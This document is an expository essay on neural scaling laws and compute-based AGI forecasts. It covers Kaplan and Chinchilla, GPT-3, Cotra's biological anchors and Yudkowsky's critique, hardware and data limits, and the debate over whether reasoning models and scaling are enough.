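OpenAI's 2018 chart showed how quickly researchers' use of computing was growing, but not how much each increase improved the results. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured this for language models, networks that learn by predicting the next piece of a text. They trained transformers with between under a thousand and 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on up to 23 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

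### Eleven per cent for ten times the computing

Kaplan and colleagues scored each model by its loss. If a model gives probability p to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p, and the reported loss is the average over many tokens. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e⁻², or 13.5 per cent. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

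When the researchers chose the best model size for each budget, the loss L fell with training compute C as

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^α, with α ≈ 0.050.

C₀ is a constant that depends on how they cut the text into tokens. Researchers call a measured regularity of this kind a scaling law. The exponent is small, so improvements are expensive:

- Ten times the computing multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, which lowers it by about 11 per cent.
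- Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ times the computing, or about a million times.

Similar laws held for the number of parameters and the amount of text, with exponents of 0.076 and 0.095. The design of the network mattered far less, and changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 only slightly affected the loss.

Optimists like the curve's regularity. It held over eight powers of ten in computing and showed no sign of bending at the upper end, so a laboratory could estimate a model's loss before training it. Sceptics point out that each further 11 per cent reduction in loss takes ten times as much computing as the one before.

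Both descriptions are accurate, but neither shows how much more a model can do when its loss falls. Suppose ten times the computing lowers the loss from 2 to about 1.78. The typical probability the model gives the right token rises from 13.5 to about 17 per cent, which looks trivial. Over a passage of 100 tokens, however, those gains multiply, and the model rates the true passage nearly three billion times as probable as before. Neither figure shows whether the model can now do a person's job.

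Kaplan and colleagues also wrote that the curve must flatten eventually, because nobody can predict text perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, describes scaling laws as local fits to data, with slopes that differ between experiments.

### GPT-3 and the scaling hypothesis

OpenAI tested the curve at a larger scale with GPT-3, which Brown, Mann and colleagues described in May 2020 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. For each token, every parameter is used in about two operations when the network makes its prediction and four more when it learns from the error. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes roughly C = 6ND operations. For GPT-3 that is about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, twice as much as for AlphaGo Zero. GPT-3's loss stayed close to the curve.

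GPT-3's abilities attracted more attention than its loss. A user could type a few examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, and GPT-3 would often continue the pattern correctly without any change to its weights. Brooks had objected in 2019 that people still designed a network for each problem, but GPT-3 was a single network that translated, answered trivia questions and did some arithmetic, although its makers had trained it only to predict text.

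The arithmetic results show that loss is a poor guide to particular abilities. A version with 13 billion parameters got about half of two-digit additions right, while the full model almost always got them right. The full model got about 80 per cent of three-digit additions right but only about a tenth of five-digit ones. Nobody could have predicted these scores from the loss curve, because sums make up such a tiny share of the Web that a model can become much better at them while its average loss barely changes.

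The scoring method can also make smooth progress look sudden, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the score rises from 3 to 59 per cent. This explains some of the apparent jumps, but a forecaster would still need to know in advance how p depends on the loss.

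In the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen drew on GPT-3 to argue that once researchers have a general design that keeps improving with size, they can get more sophisticated behaviour simply by training larger networks on more data. The behaviour appears because it is the easiest way to predict the data. A network first learns which words are common, then grammar. After that, most of its remaining errors occur where a good prediction requires knowing a fact, remembering what a character wants or following an argument. The last small reductions in loss could therefore matter more than the large early ones.

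This is a plausible reason to read the curve optimistically, but it gives no figure for the loss at which a network would reason as well as a person. Scaling has worked well since then. Scott Alexander, a blogger who follows AI forecasting, wrote in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that the scaling laws had mostly held and that improvement since 2020 had come from computing. The stronger claim, that size and data are enough, was never tested on its own, because developers also trained their models on human feedback and, from 2024, to reason at length before answering.

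### Smaller models and more text

Kaplan and colleagues had advised laboratories to spend most of their extra computing power on larger models. For a tenfold increase in computing power, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger but only 1.8 times as much training text. Laboratories followed this advice. By early 2022 the largest model that used all its parameters for every token had 530 billion of them, but it was trained on no more text than GPT-3.

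Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that model size and training text should grow equally, each by a factor of about 3.2 for ten times the computing. They traced part of the difference from Kaplan and colleagues' result to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Training works best when the rate shrinks steadily and reaches its lowest value as the text runs out. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for every model and read off the loss partway through to estimate the result of a shorter run. A model stopped midway does worse than one whose schedule ends there, so this method gave too poor an estimate of short runs on little text and distorted the comparison between size and data. Many of the earlier models were also very small.

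Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their rule by training Chinchilla with the same computing budget as Gopher, an earlier model that had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters and more than four times as much training text. It scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, which was over seven points more than Gopher.

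They also fitted a formula that separates the sources of error:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the unpredictability of text itself, the second term comes from the model's limited size, and the third from its limited training data. With the fitted constants, limited size adds 0.05 to Gopher's loss and limited data adds 0.25. For Chinchilla, the figures are 0.08 and 0.16.

The floor E, which they put at 1.69, also changes the earlier worked example. A model with a loss of 2 could never halve it, however much its makers spent, because a loss of 1 would be below the floor. The million-fold figure is correct for Kaplan's formula, which has no floor. In a formula with a floor, only the part of the loss above E can keep shrinking.

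The constants in the Chinchilla scaling law are less certain than they first appeared. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which tried to replicate the fit from partly reconstructed data, found the reported confidence intervals implausibly narrow. The revised fit still supported increasing model size and the amount of training text at about the same rate.

This was mixed news for hardware optimists. Better use of the same computers had produced a better model, which supported hopes of quick progress. But if text must grow with the square root of computing, a hundredfold increase in computing requires ten times as much text, which making more chips doesn't provide.

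### Parrots and a wall

Some critics thought the curve measured the wrong thing. In March 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, after a dispute over it that ended with Gebru leaving Google. Most of the paper concerns the energy large models use, prejudices in unchecked training text, and readers who mistake fluent writing for meaning. Its title refers to the claim that a language model strings words together according to how they usually combine, "without any reference to meaning". Bender and Alexander Koller had argued in 2020 that a learner who sees only text can't work out what the text is about.

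This claim is about understanding and includes no forecast. But it implies that a network trained on symbols alone will not represent the things they stand for, which can be tested. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, its moves fit the altered board. Othello is far simpler than the world people write about, so the result refutes only the general principle. Later models also learned from images, so the original argument does not cover them. The practical warnings have held up better, because models still produce fluent falsehoods and their energy use has grown enormously.

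Marcus applied his 2018 criticisms to scaling in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, which the magazine Nautilus published in March 2022. He recalled that Geoffrey Hinton had said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, yet no radiologist had lost a job to AI. He argued that scaling laws are observations, like Moore's law, and could stop holding. He also argued that they measure how well models predict words, whereas people need machines that understand. Studies of models larger than GPT-3 had found that size helped less with truthfulness, toxicity and common sense than with fluency. He again recommended combining neural networks with the explicit symbols used in older AI.

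Marcus was right that a lower loss does not guarantee a truthful model. OpenAI reported in the same year that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those of the full GPT-3. Training on human feedback, also a kind of deep learning, had reduced a fault that scale had not fixed. The headline was still wrong as a forecast. A year later, GPT-4 reasoned far better than GPT-3, and by February 2026, according to Alexander's retrospective, models were handling tasks that take people hours. Marcus has since argued that models with code interpreters attached are the combination he recommended. That is a fair point about design, but it does not support his claim that progress was about to stall.

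### How much computing is a brain worth?

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, revisited the question of how much computing power matches the brain's. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, summarised what he had learned from the literature and more than 30 experts. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, ten times Moravec's estimate, is enough to do everything the brain does, given the right software. He thought it less than 10 per cent likely that more than 10²¹ is needed.

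Carlsmith relied mainly on counting the signals that pass through synapses. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. He thought each neuron fires once every one to ten seconds, less often than many earlier estimates assumed, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations for each signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Modelling when each neuron fires, at 100 to a million operations a second per neuron, gives the same range. He guessed that learning and the brain's slower chemical signals would not add much.

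Carlsmith also repeated Moravec's calculation from the retina. Moravec had assumed that the retina detects edges and movement, but it also anticipates motion and adapts to different light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output need roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Carlsmith treated this as only weak evidence that his main range was too low, because a network may use far more operations than the task requires.

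The laws of physics require at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules to erase one bit of information at body temperature, so a 20-watt brain can erase no more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. This limits the brain's computing only if each useful operation erases at least one bit.

Carlsmith's central estimate implied that computers as powerful as the brain already existed. In 2020 a graphics card that cost about $10,000 could perform up to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so ten of them matched a brain, and Japan's Fugaku supercomputer matched 400. Nobody had built AGI, and Carlsmith didn't expect it to follow automatically, because a machine that can run an intelligent program may be far too small to train one. But he saw that training changes the old objection about software, because it uses computing and data to produce programs that nobody knows how to write. One can therefore at least try to estimate the difficulty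 of the software in FLOP.

### Cotra's anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, made that estimate in a long report that she released in September 2020. Her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, called the numbers "very much in flux". She was forecasting transformative AI, and asked when somebody could afford to train it. Much of her forecast depended on a network the size of a brain, and its calculation went roughly like this:

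1. Take Carlsmith's estimate for the brain and multiply it by ten, in case networks are less efficient, which gives 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.
2. Estimate from existing networks how many examples such a large one would need. The answer is around 10¹³.
3. Decide how long the network must work on each example before it learns whether it did well. Cotra called this the horizon.
4. Multiply the three numbers together.
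5. Reduce the total each year as algorithms improve, and find the year in which falling prices and growing budgets make it affordable.

A task with a horizon of one second therefore takes 10¹⁶ × 1 × 10¹³ = 10²⁹ FLOP, while one with a horizon of a day takes about 10³⁴. Nobody knew which horizon was right. A long job such as writing an essay might break down into short ones, such as writing a good next sentence, in which case a short horizon would be enough. Cotra divided her probability among several horizons and added three quite different comparisons, or "anchors".

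| Anchor | Assumption | Rough training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | AI learns with the computing a brain performs while growing up | 10²⁴, or about 10²⁸ after Cotra's adjustments | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, examples lasting seconds or minutes | 10²⁹ at one second | 20% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, examples lasting hours or days | 10³⁴ at one day | 30% |
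| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, examples lasting months or years | 3 × 10³⁶ at one year | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, very long examples | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | AI needs all the computing that animals' nervous systems performed over evolutionary history | Above 10⁴⁰ | 10% |

Epoch AI explained in a guide to the report that the remaining 10 per cent covered the possibility that all the anchors were much too low.

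These numbers span more than twelve powers of ten. In 2020, the $10,000 graphics card could perform about 10²² operations in three years at full speed, or 10¹⁸ per dollar, so 10³⁶ operations would have cost 10¹⁸ dollars. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* gave the same order of magnitude, a million trillion dollars, for the most demanding kind of training. But Cotra expected computing prices to keep falling, algorithms to keep improving and budgets eventually to reach a trillion dollars. Averaging over the anchors, her model gave a median of 2052, according to Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), and almost an 80 per cent chance by 2100.

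One reader of the draft compared it to a climate model, because anyone who disagreed with an assumption could change it and see the result. Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on the subject, was more cautious, noting that experts had worked on climate modelling for decades while this method had hardly any history. He also identified the method's main assumption, that computing power is the bottleneck. That could be wrong, because researchers might have the money for 10¹³ attempts at scientific research and still not know how to set them up or score them.

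In August 2022 Cotra brought her own median forward to about 2040, with a 15 per cent chance by 2030. She now thought an AI that could do most AI research would be enough, since it could speed up the rest, and that programming might need only short horizons.

Hoffmann's result pushed her towards a later date, because she had based the size of the network on the brain, and a network of that size now seemed to need more data than she had thought. A reader objected that the old training recipe still worked, so discovering a better one could only bring AGI closer. The new law implies a later date if AGI requires a brain-sized network trained in the best way, but an earlier one if AGI only requires reaching a certain loss. The objection is stronger, because nobody had shown that an AI must have as many parameters as a brain has synapses.

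### Yudkowsky against biology

Yudkowsky expected AGI sooner than Cotra did, but rejected her method completely. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) wrote imaginary conversations with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others who had used biology to predict when AGI would arrive. He included himself, because in 1999, at nineteen, he had predicted that superhuman AI would most realistically arrive in 2020.

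In his account the date depends on three things: how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate the first, but they can't graph the second and know almost nothing about the third. The computing needed falls as knowledge grows, so the available computing must eventually be enough, but forecasters can't tell when from the trend in available computing alone.

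Yudkowsky argued that the brain's computing power is not a sound basis for predicting when AGI will arrive. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He argued that they also use computing operations differently, and thought people find the comparison of operations persuasive only because they know less about how brains and future AIs compute than about how they use power.

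He also cited Platt's law, a half-serious rule that people always put strong AI thirty years away. Cotra had published in 2020 and rounded her median to 2050, thirty years later. He suspected that a model with so many adjustable numbers can produce whatever date already feels reasonable.

Lastly, he doubted that the method whose cost Cotra was estimating would work. He mostly suspected that the GPT design would stop improving soon after GPT-3, and that a version scaled up to the size of a brain would behave "like GPT-4 would, but not much better". In that case, Cotra's calculation would give the cost of something that was not AGI.

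### The replies

The top-voted comment under Yudkowsky's post came from Carl Shulman, who had written with Sandberg in 2010 about AGI limited by software. Shulman argued that progress comes from computing, researchers' work and time, and that forecasters should model computing most carefully because it had grown by many powers of ten and the number of researchers by only a few. He added that much new software depends on faster machines, which let researchers run more experiments and use methods that would once have been too slow to be worthwhile.

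Shulman argued from the brain and evolution that AGI was unlikely to need less computing than an insect's brain, or much more than evolution had used. Spending was rising so fast that AI would soon cross a large part of that range, but spending could not keep rising at that rate. He concluded that the chance of AGI per year should be unusually high during the boom, and lower afterwards if AGI had not arrived and chips had stopped improving.

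Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher, answered that a slowly growing workforce does not mean slowly changing methods. She asked whether Eliza, a 1960s chatbot that followed simple scripts, could compete with GPT-3 on any computer. Mark Xu replied that each method improves with more computing only up to a point, and that new methods raise that point. Progress can then seem to come smoothly from more computing even though it depends on a series of inventions. Kosoy thought this might justify treating the brain as an upper bound. But she saw no reason to expect a brain-sized network running current algorithms to perform like a brain, and nobody in the exchange offered her one.

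Other readers disputed Yudkowsky's account of Moravec, which had him predicting in his 1988 book that strong AI would arrive in about 2010. Paul Christiano pointed out that Moravec had expected a humanlike computer to cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030, and another reader found a heading in the book that put human equivalence forty years away, in 2028. Shulman thought Moravec's methods were "looking pretty good". AI was years behind Moravec's forecasts, but the boom had come at roughly the amounts of computing he had pointed to. The correction weakens Yudkowsky's evidence that forecasting AI from computing power never works, but doesn't affect his argument that it shouldn't work.

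In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Karnofsky denied that Cotra had assumed AGI would come from existing methods. She had estimated when one route would become affordable, and someone might well find a cheaper one before then, so he read her forecast as a soft upper bound on the date. Against Platt's law, he noted that people using the same report had reached medians of fifteen years or less, while his own was forty. This spread shows that users of the model did not have to arrive at thirty years, but also that the answer depended heavily on the judgement of whoever filled in the numbers.

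The argument for the upper bound depends on the assumption that the compute-heavy route works. Karnofsky thought that something close to the GPT design, with decades of refinement, probably would work, and Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't. Both accepted the argument's logic, but nobody could check in 2021 who was right about the design.

### What the next five years did to the argument

Alexander reviewed the dispute in February 2026 and found that Cotra had been nearly right about prices and about companies' willingness to spend. Her largest error was in algorithmic progress, which she had estimated at about 30 per cent a year. Epoch AI's later data suggested 200 per cent. She had written that she spent the least time on this part, and had based it mainly on one study of image recognition. An early critic who writes as Nostalgebraist had warned that such an elaborate model could depend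 on one or two rough guesses.

Effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, had grown about 10.7-fold a year, compared with the roughly 3.6-fold implied by Cotra's assumptions. If AGI needed 10¹² times as much effective compute as GPT-3, constant growth of 3.6-fold a year would reach that level in 22 years, in 2042. Growth of 10.7-fold a year would reach it in 12 years, in 2032. A tenfold error in the requirement would move either date by less than two years, so the growth rate mattered much more than the details of the brain. Cotra expected growth to slow, so her own median was later. When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 revision of her model, the forecast for AGI became 2030.

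That helps Cotra against the charge that the brain estimates made her forecast worthless, since they could be off by a factor of a hundred without changing the forecast much. It doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky, who doubted whether the unknown computing requirement was anywhere near the brain's computing power. Charlie Steiner had suggested in the comments that better software might change the requirement by more than twenty powers of ten, and an error that large would outweigh every other number in the model.

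Yudkowsky's guess that the GPT design would stall near GPT-4 is hard to judge. Models went well past that level, but partly because developers trained them to reason at length, which goes beyond the approach he described. Alexander did not count that change as the new paradigm Yudkowsky had expected, but credited Yudkowsky with arguing that AGI would come before 2050, either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because people found something better first.

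Some later forecasters still used effective compute but no longer based their estimates on the brain. The AI Futures Project estimates the effective compute needed to automate programming from the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. Forecasters can check that measurement whenever a new model appears, which they could not do with a count of synapses.

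## 2023 to 2026: can computing keep growing, and is it enough?

By 2023 forecasters could make the argument from computing power without referring to the brain, but they still had to assume that computing would keep growing. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimated in *From AGI to ASI* that each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third. Multiplied together, these trends increase effective compute a little over elevenfold a year. Physical laws, factory capacity and available investment limit the first two trends. Even if those limits are far away, a sceptic can doubt that more computing will turn current methods into AGI.

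### Power, chips, text and money

In August 2024 Epoch AI estimated how large a single training run could be in 2030 under each limit it could identify. Its middle estimates were:

| Limit | Largest training run (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁹ | 10,000 |
| Production of chips | 9 × 10²⁹ | 45,000 |
| Training data | 2 × 10³⁰ | 100,000 |
| Shortest possible time for each training step | 3 × 10³¹ | 1.5 million |

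On these figures electricity runs short first. A training run of C operations that lasts t seconds draws

P = C·w / (u·f·t)

watts, where f is the top speed of one chip, u the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice, and w the power it draws. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, has a top speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and draws about 1,400 watts, counting its share of the servers and cooling. At 40 per cent of top speed, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days takes 290,000 of these chips and 0.4 gigawatts, the output of a medium-sized power station. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ would take 80 gigawatts. Epoch AI thought such a run feasible because later chips do more work per watt, runs can last longer, and a company can spread one run over several sites.

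By late 2026 builders were adding power on that scale, though for all AI work combined. SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks chips and data centres, expected more than 50 gigawatts of new data centres in 2027, about a tenth of average electricity use in the United States. It was less sure about 2028, and thought the biggest single risk to American construction was a prolonged freeze on permits in Texas.

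According to Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end*, the law has stalled on some measures and is approaching physical limits on others. But computing per dollar has kept improving. For AI chips, it doubles every 1.7 years by Epoch AI's figure, or grows 1.5-fold a year. In 2024 Epoch AI expected the tightest shortages in fast memory and in packaging, the step that joins memory to processors.

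For text, one can work out the limit from Chinchilla, which learned from about 20 tokens for every parameter. A run that follows its recipe on D tokens has D/20 parameters, so it takes

C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3D².

Epoch AI estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. That is enough for a training run of 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 1,350 times GPT-4's training compute. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, they would reach that size in 2028. Developers can also reuse text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that text is almost as useful the second, third and fourth time as the first. Training on the same text four times would raise the compute limit sixteenfold. Since 2024, developers have also used more of their compute for reinforcement learning, which requires problems with checkable answers rather than more prose.

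Spending growth has the clearest limit. If yearly spending on AI hardware started at half a trillion dollars and kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would reach nearly $8 trillion after three years and almost $20 trillion after four, the latter about two thirds of US annual output. Spending growth therefore has to slow by about 2030, unless AI makes the economy much larger. But even if spending stayed flat, better chips and algorithms would still raise effective compute 4.5-fold a year, so a thousandfold increase would take about four and a half years instead of three. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because researchers need growing amounts of computing to find better algorithms.

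None of these limits seemed close at Anthropic, a leading AI company. METR staff spent eleven weeks with its internal data and saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data for the following twelve months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They had little confidence in this conclusion, and outsiders can't check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

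### Dettmers against Fu

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and an expert on running models with fewer bits per number, thought the useful growth of hardware had already nearly ended. His December 2025 blog post, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, starts from the point that a computer has to move information as well as process it. Smaller transistors make arithmetic much more efficient but help less with moving data, because data takes longer to travel greater distances. Dettmers wrote that engineers could easily build a chip that does 10 exaflops, but its memory could not supply data fast enough to keep it in use.

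The usual way to express this is

speed = the smaller of (top speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte).

An H100 reads about 3.35 × 10¹² bytes a second, so it must do about 300 operations with each byte to reach its top speed. When a model writes one token for one user, the chip uses each two-byte weight in two operations, or one per byte, so it runs at about 0.3% of its top speed. Serving hundreds of users together lets the chip read each weight once and use it for all of them, which helps to explain why Dettmers thought efficient use of large models required a large customer base.

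According to Dettmers, graphics chips reached their best performance per dollar around 2018. Later gains came from changes that designers can make only once, such as adding special circuits for multiplying matrices, stacking memory, and using numbers of 16, then 8, then 4 bits. He expected the gains from arranging chips better within racks and data centres to run out in 2026 or 2027. Each equal step in AI performance requires multiplying the computing used. Exponentially better chips had offset that growth, but without them the cost grows exponentially. He expected scaling to continue for one or two more years.

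Epoch AI's price figures count against the 2018 date. Dettmers could answer that part of that improvement came from using shorter numbers, and this method is limited, since going from 4 bits to 1 allows only two more halvings. More importantly, he never estimates how much computing AGI needs, so even if he is right about the limit on hardware, he hasn't shown that AGI lies beyond it. The claim in his title also depends on a demanding definition of AGI, which includes physical work. He expects robots to have limited effects because data about the physical world costs too much to collect, but that has no bearing on a system that does only intellectual work.

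Dan Fu of the University of California, San Diego, replied the same month, and Together AI, where he also works, summarised his reply in its *Research POV* (2025). Fu argued that leading training runs used only about 20 per cent of their chips' top speed, and that chips running models for users often reached less than 10 per cent. He added that existing models did not yet reflect the computing power available, because developers had trained them on old hardware and had yet to make full use of clusters with more than 100,000 of the newest chips.

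Using the chips perfectly would make training five times faster. That equals about fourteen months of growth at a fourfold yearly rate, and Fu's headroom is another gain that engineers can make only once. His point about lag was more useful because it implied that models would soon improve even if chips did not. Dettmers had found the improvements of 2025 unimpressive and suspected a plateau, but on the evidence of 2026, Fu was right about the near future.

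The two men agreed on more than their titles suggest. The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026) records a debate in which both urged people to use AI agents. Fu said agents could already help write code for graphics chips, which he considered among the hardest programming work. But Dettmers had also spent more than 100 hours building an agent system to handle his email, and when he timed it against ordinary Gmail, Gmail was faster.

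### The extrapolation of June 2024

Irpan (2024), a machine-learning researcher, described two theories about whether computing is enough. In the first, scaling is hard but people will manage it, and most remaining problems will disappear. In the second, scaling will reach its limits before AGI, and further progress will require ideas far from current methods.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known argument for the first theory in *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024:

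1. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, models went from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student.
2. Effective compute grew by roughly five powers of ten over that period.
3. Computing and algorithms were each adding about half a power of ten a year, and investment was rising, so a similar increase was likely by the end of 2027.
4. Developers would also remove handicaps, for instance by giving models tools and time to think.
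5. Another jump of the same size would produce systems able to do the work of an AI researcher.

Steps 2 and 3 are based on measurements, though the estimates for algorithms are rough. Step 5 requires a scale on which the distance from preschooler to student equals the distance from student to researcher, and no such scale exists. A school pupil is also a poor comparison for GPT-4, which could answer legal questions better than most adults but failed puzzles that children can solve.

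In the same month Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI scaling myths*. Like earlier critics, they objected that scaling laws do not predict the abilities people care about. They thought developers had almost run out of good training text, and that customers' demand for cheap, fast models was leading them to make models smaller. They saw "virtually no chance" that scaling alone would lead to AGI. The objection about abilities is a good reply to step 5. But their conclusion is hard to test, because no leading developer went on to rely on scaling alone.

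### Disappointing models, and models that think for longer

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had helped build AlexNet, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had levelled off. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "there is no wall". OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it did worse on mathematics than smaller models the company had already released.

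Those smaller models were reasoning models. OpenAI had shown the first, o1, in September 2024. It used reinforcement learning to train o1 to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, and rewarded chains that led to correct answers. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the problems and o1 solved 74 per cent. When o1 tried each problem 64 times and gave its most common answer, it reached 83 per cent. Its score rose fairly steadily with each doubling of the computing used, both in reinforcement learning and in answering.

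The press reports were therefore right about one way of using computing power but misleading about AI as a whole. The sceptics had said that progress would need new methods, and reasoning models did need a new training method, but it worked by giving computing power another use. It also changed the costs, because a developer pays for pre-training once, while long reasoning adds a cost to every question.

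Executives became more optimistic while the press was reporting a plateau. According to *The case for AGI by 2030*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind shortened his estimate of the time until AGI from "as soon as 10 years" in autumn 2024 to three to five years by January 2025. Such statements are weak evidence because the executives were raising money, but they suggest that the unreleased reasoning models impressed those who had seen them.

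In a survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in March 2025, 76 per cent of the researchers who responded said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The 475 respondents, about two thirds of them from universities, had volunteered, so they may not represent the field.

The question also gives no date and leaves open whether training a model to reason counts as a current approach. A researcher could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI by 2030 through a new method. The wording of such questions greatly affects the answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes another survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

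### What might be missing

Sutskever kept his view after reasoning models succeeded. He called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said the field was now back in an age of research, "just with big computers" (quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*). In an interview in November 2025, he argued that models generalise far worse than people. He said they do brilliantly on tests but then, when asked to fix a bug, bring back one they had just fixed. He compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins every contest, but will probably have a less impressive career than a gifted student who practised for 100 hours.

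One reply, which a reader of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, found especially helpful, is that laboratories scale because it works, and if it stopped working, they would all turn their people and computers to finding whatever was missing. This makes a long halt less likely, but nobody can say how quickly the search would succeed. Sutskever doubted scaling but did not think AGI was remote. He estimated that a system that learns as well as a person would take five to twenty years.

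Yann LeCun, who built early convolutional networks, left Meta in 2025 to start the company AMI Labs. He thinks that predicting every word or pixel is the wrong task. He proposes systems that compress their input into a more abstract description, discard detail that nobody could predict, and forecast how that description will change. An agent could then test actions in its model of the world before taking them. A robot using one such system moved objects it had never seen before. Transformer's article illustrates the motive for this approach by comparing a teenager, who can learn to drive in about fifty supervised hours, with Waymo's cars, which have covered more than 200 million miles.

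People do learn from far less experience than language models do, but whether that rules out AGI depends on the kind of work. A company can train a model once and copy it millions of times, so inefficient learning matters little where examples are plentiful or a computer can generate them. It is a serious problem for jobs that few people have ever done. LeCun's alternative has also not yet matched language models on long intellectual tasks.

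Another of his arguments, from 2023, makes a prediction that others can check. If a model goes irrecoverably wrong with probability ε at each step, it completes n steps with probability

(1 − ε)ⁿ,

which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun thought only a redesign could cure this. The conclusion follows if ε stays fixed and the model can't notice its mistakes. Otherwise long tasks become possible as ε falls, since a model has an even chance of finishing about 0.69/ε steps.

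In an October 2025 lecture, Gary Marcus repeated his 2022 warning that scaling laws could stop holding, and argued that they had begun to fail. As evidence, R&D World reports, he said that Meta's Llama 4 fell below the expected curve, that GPT-5 "was just okay" after a three-year wait, and that models still failed to label the parts of an elephant. He also had a new ally in Rich Sutton, who praised his account of the limits of language models. R&D World calls this a reversal, but Sutton's 2019 essay had recommended methods that discover things for themselves, and a language model learns mostly from what people have written.

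GPT-5 also persuaded people in government, including Sriram Krishnan, a White House official, who declared the idea of AGI arriving soon "disproven". *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress* compares this to someone hearing a warning about Covid in November 2019 and calling it a false alarm in February 2020 because nobody they knew was ill. One disappointing release could count against a forecast of AGI in the same year, but not against a forecast for 2028.

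In 2026 Marcus claimed Altman's support in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*. Altman had said he would bet that someone would find a design that improved on the transformer as much as the transformer had improved on its predecessors. He could predict this without believing that the transformer falls short of AGI, but the prediction is in some tension with his January 2025 statement that OpenAI already knew how to build AGI.

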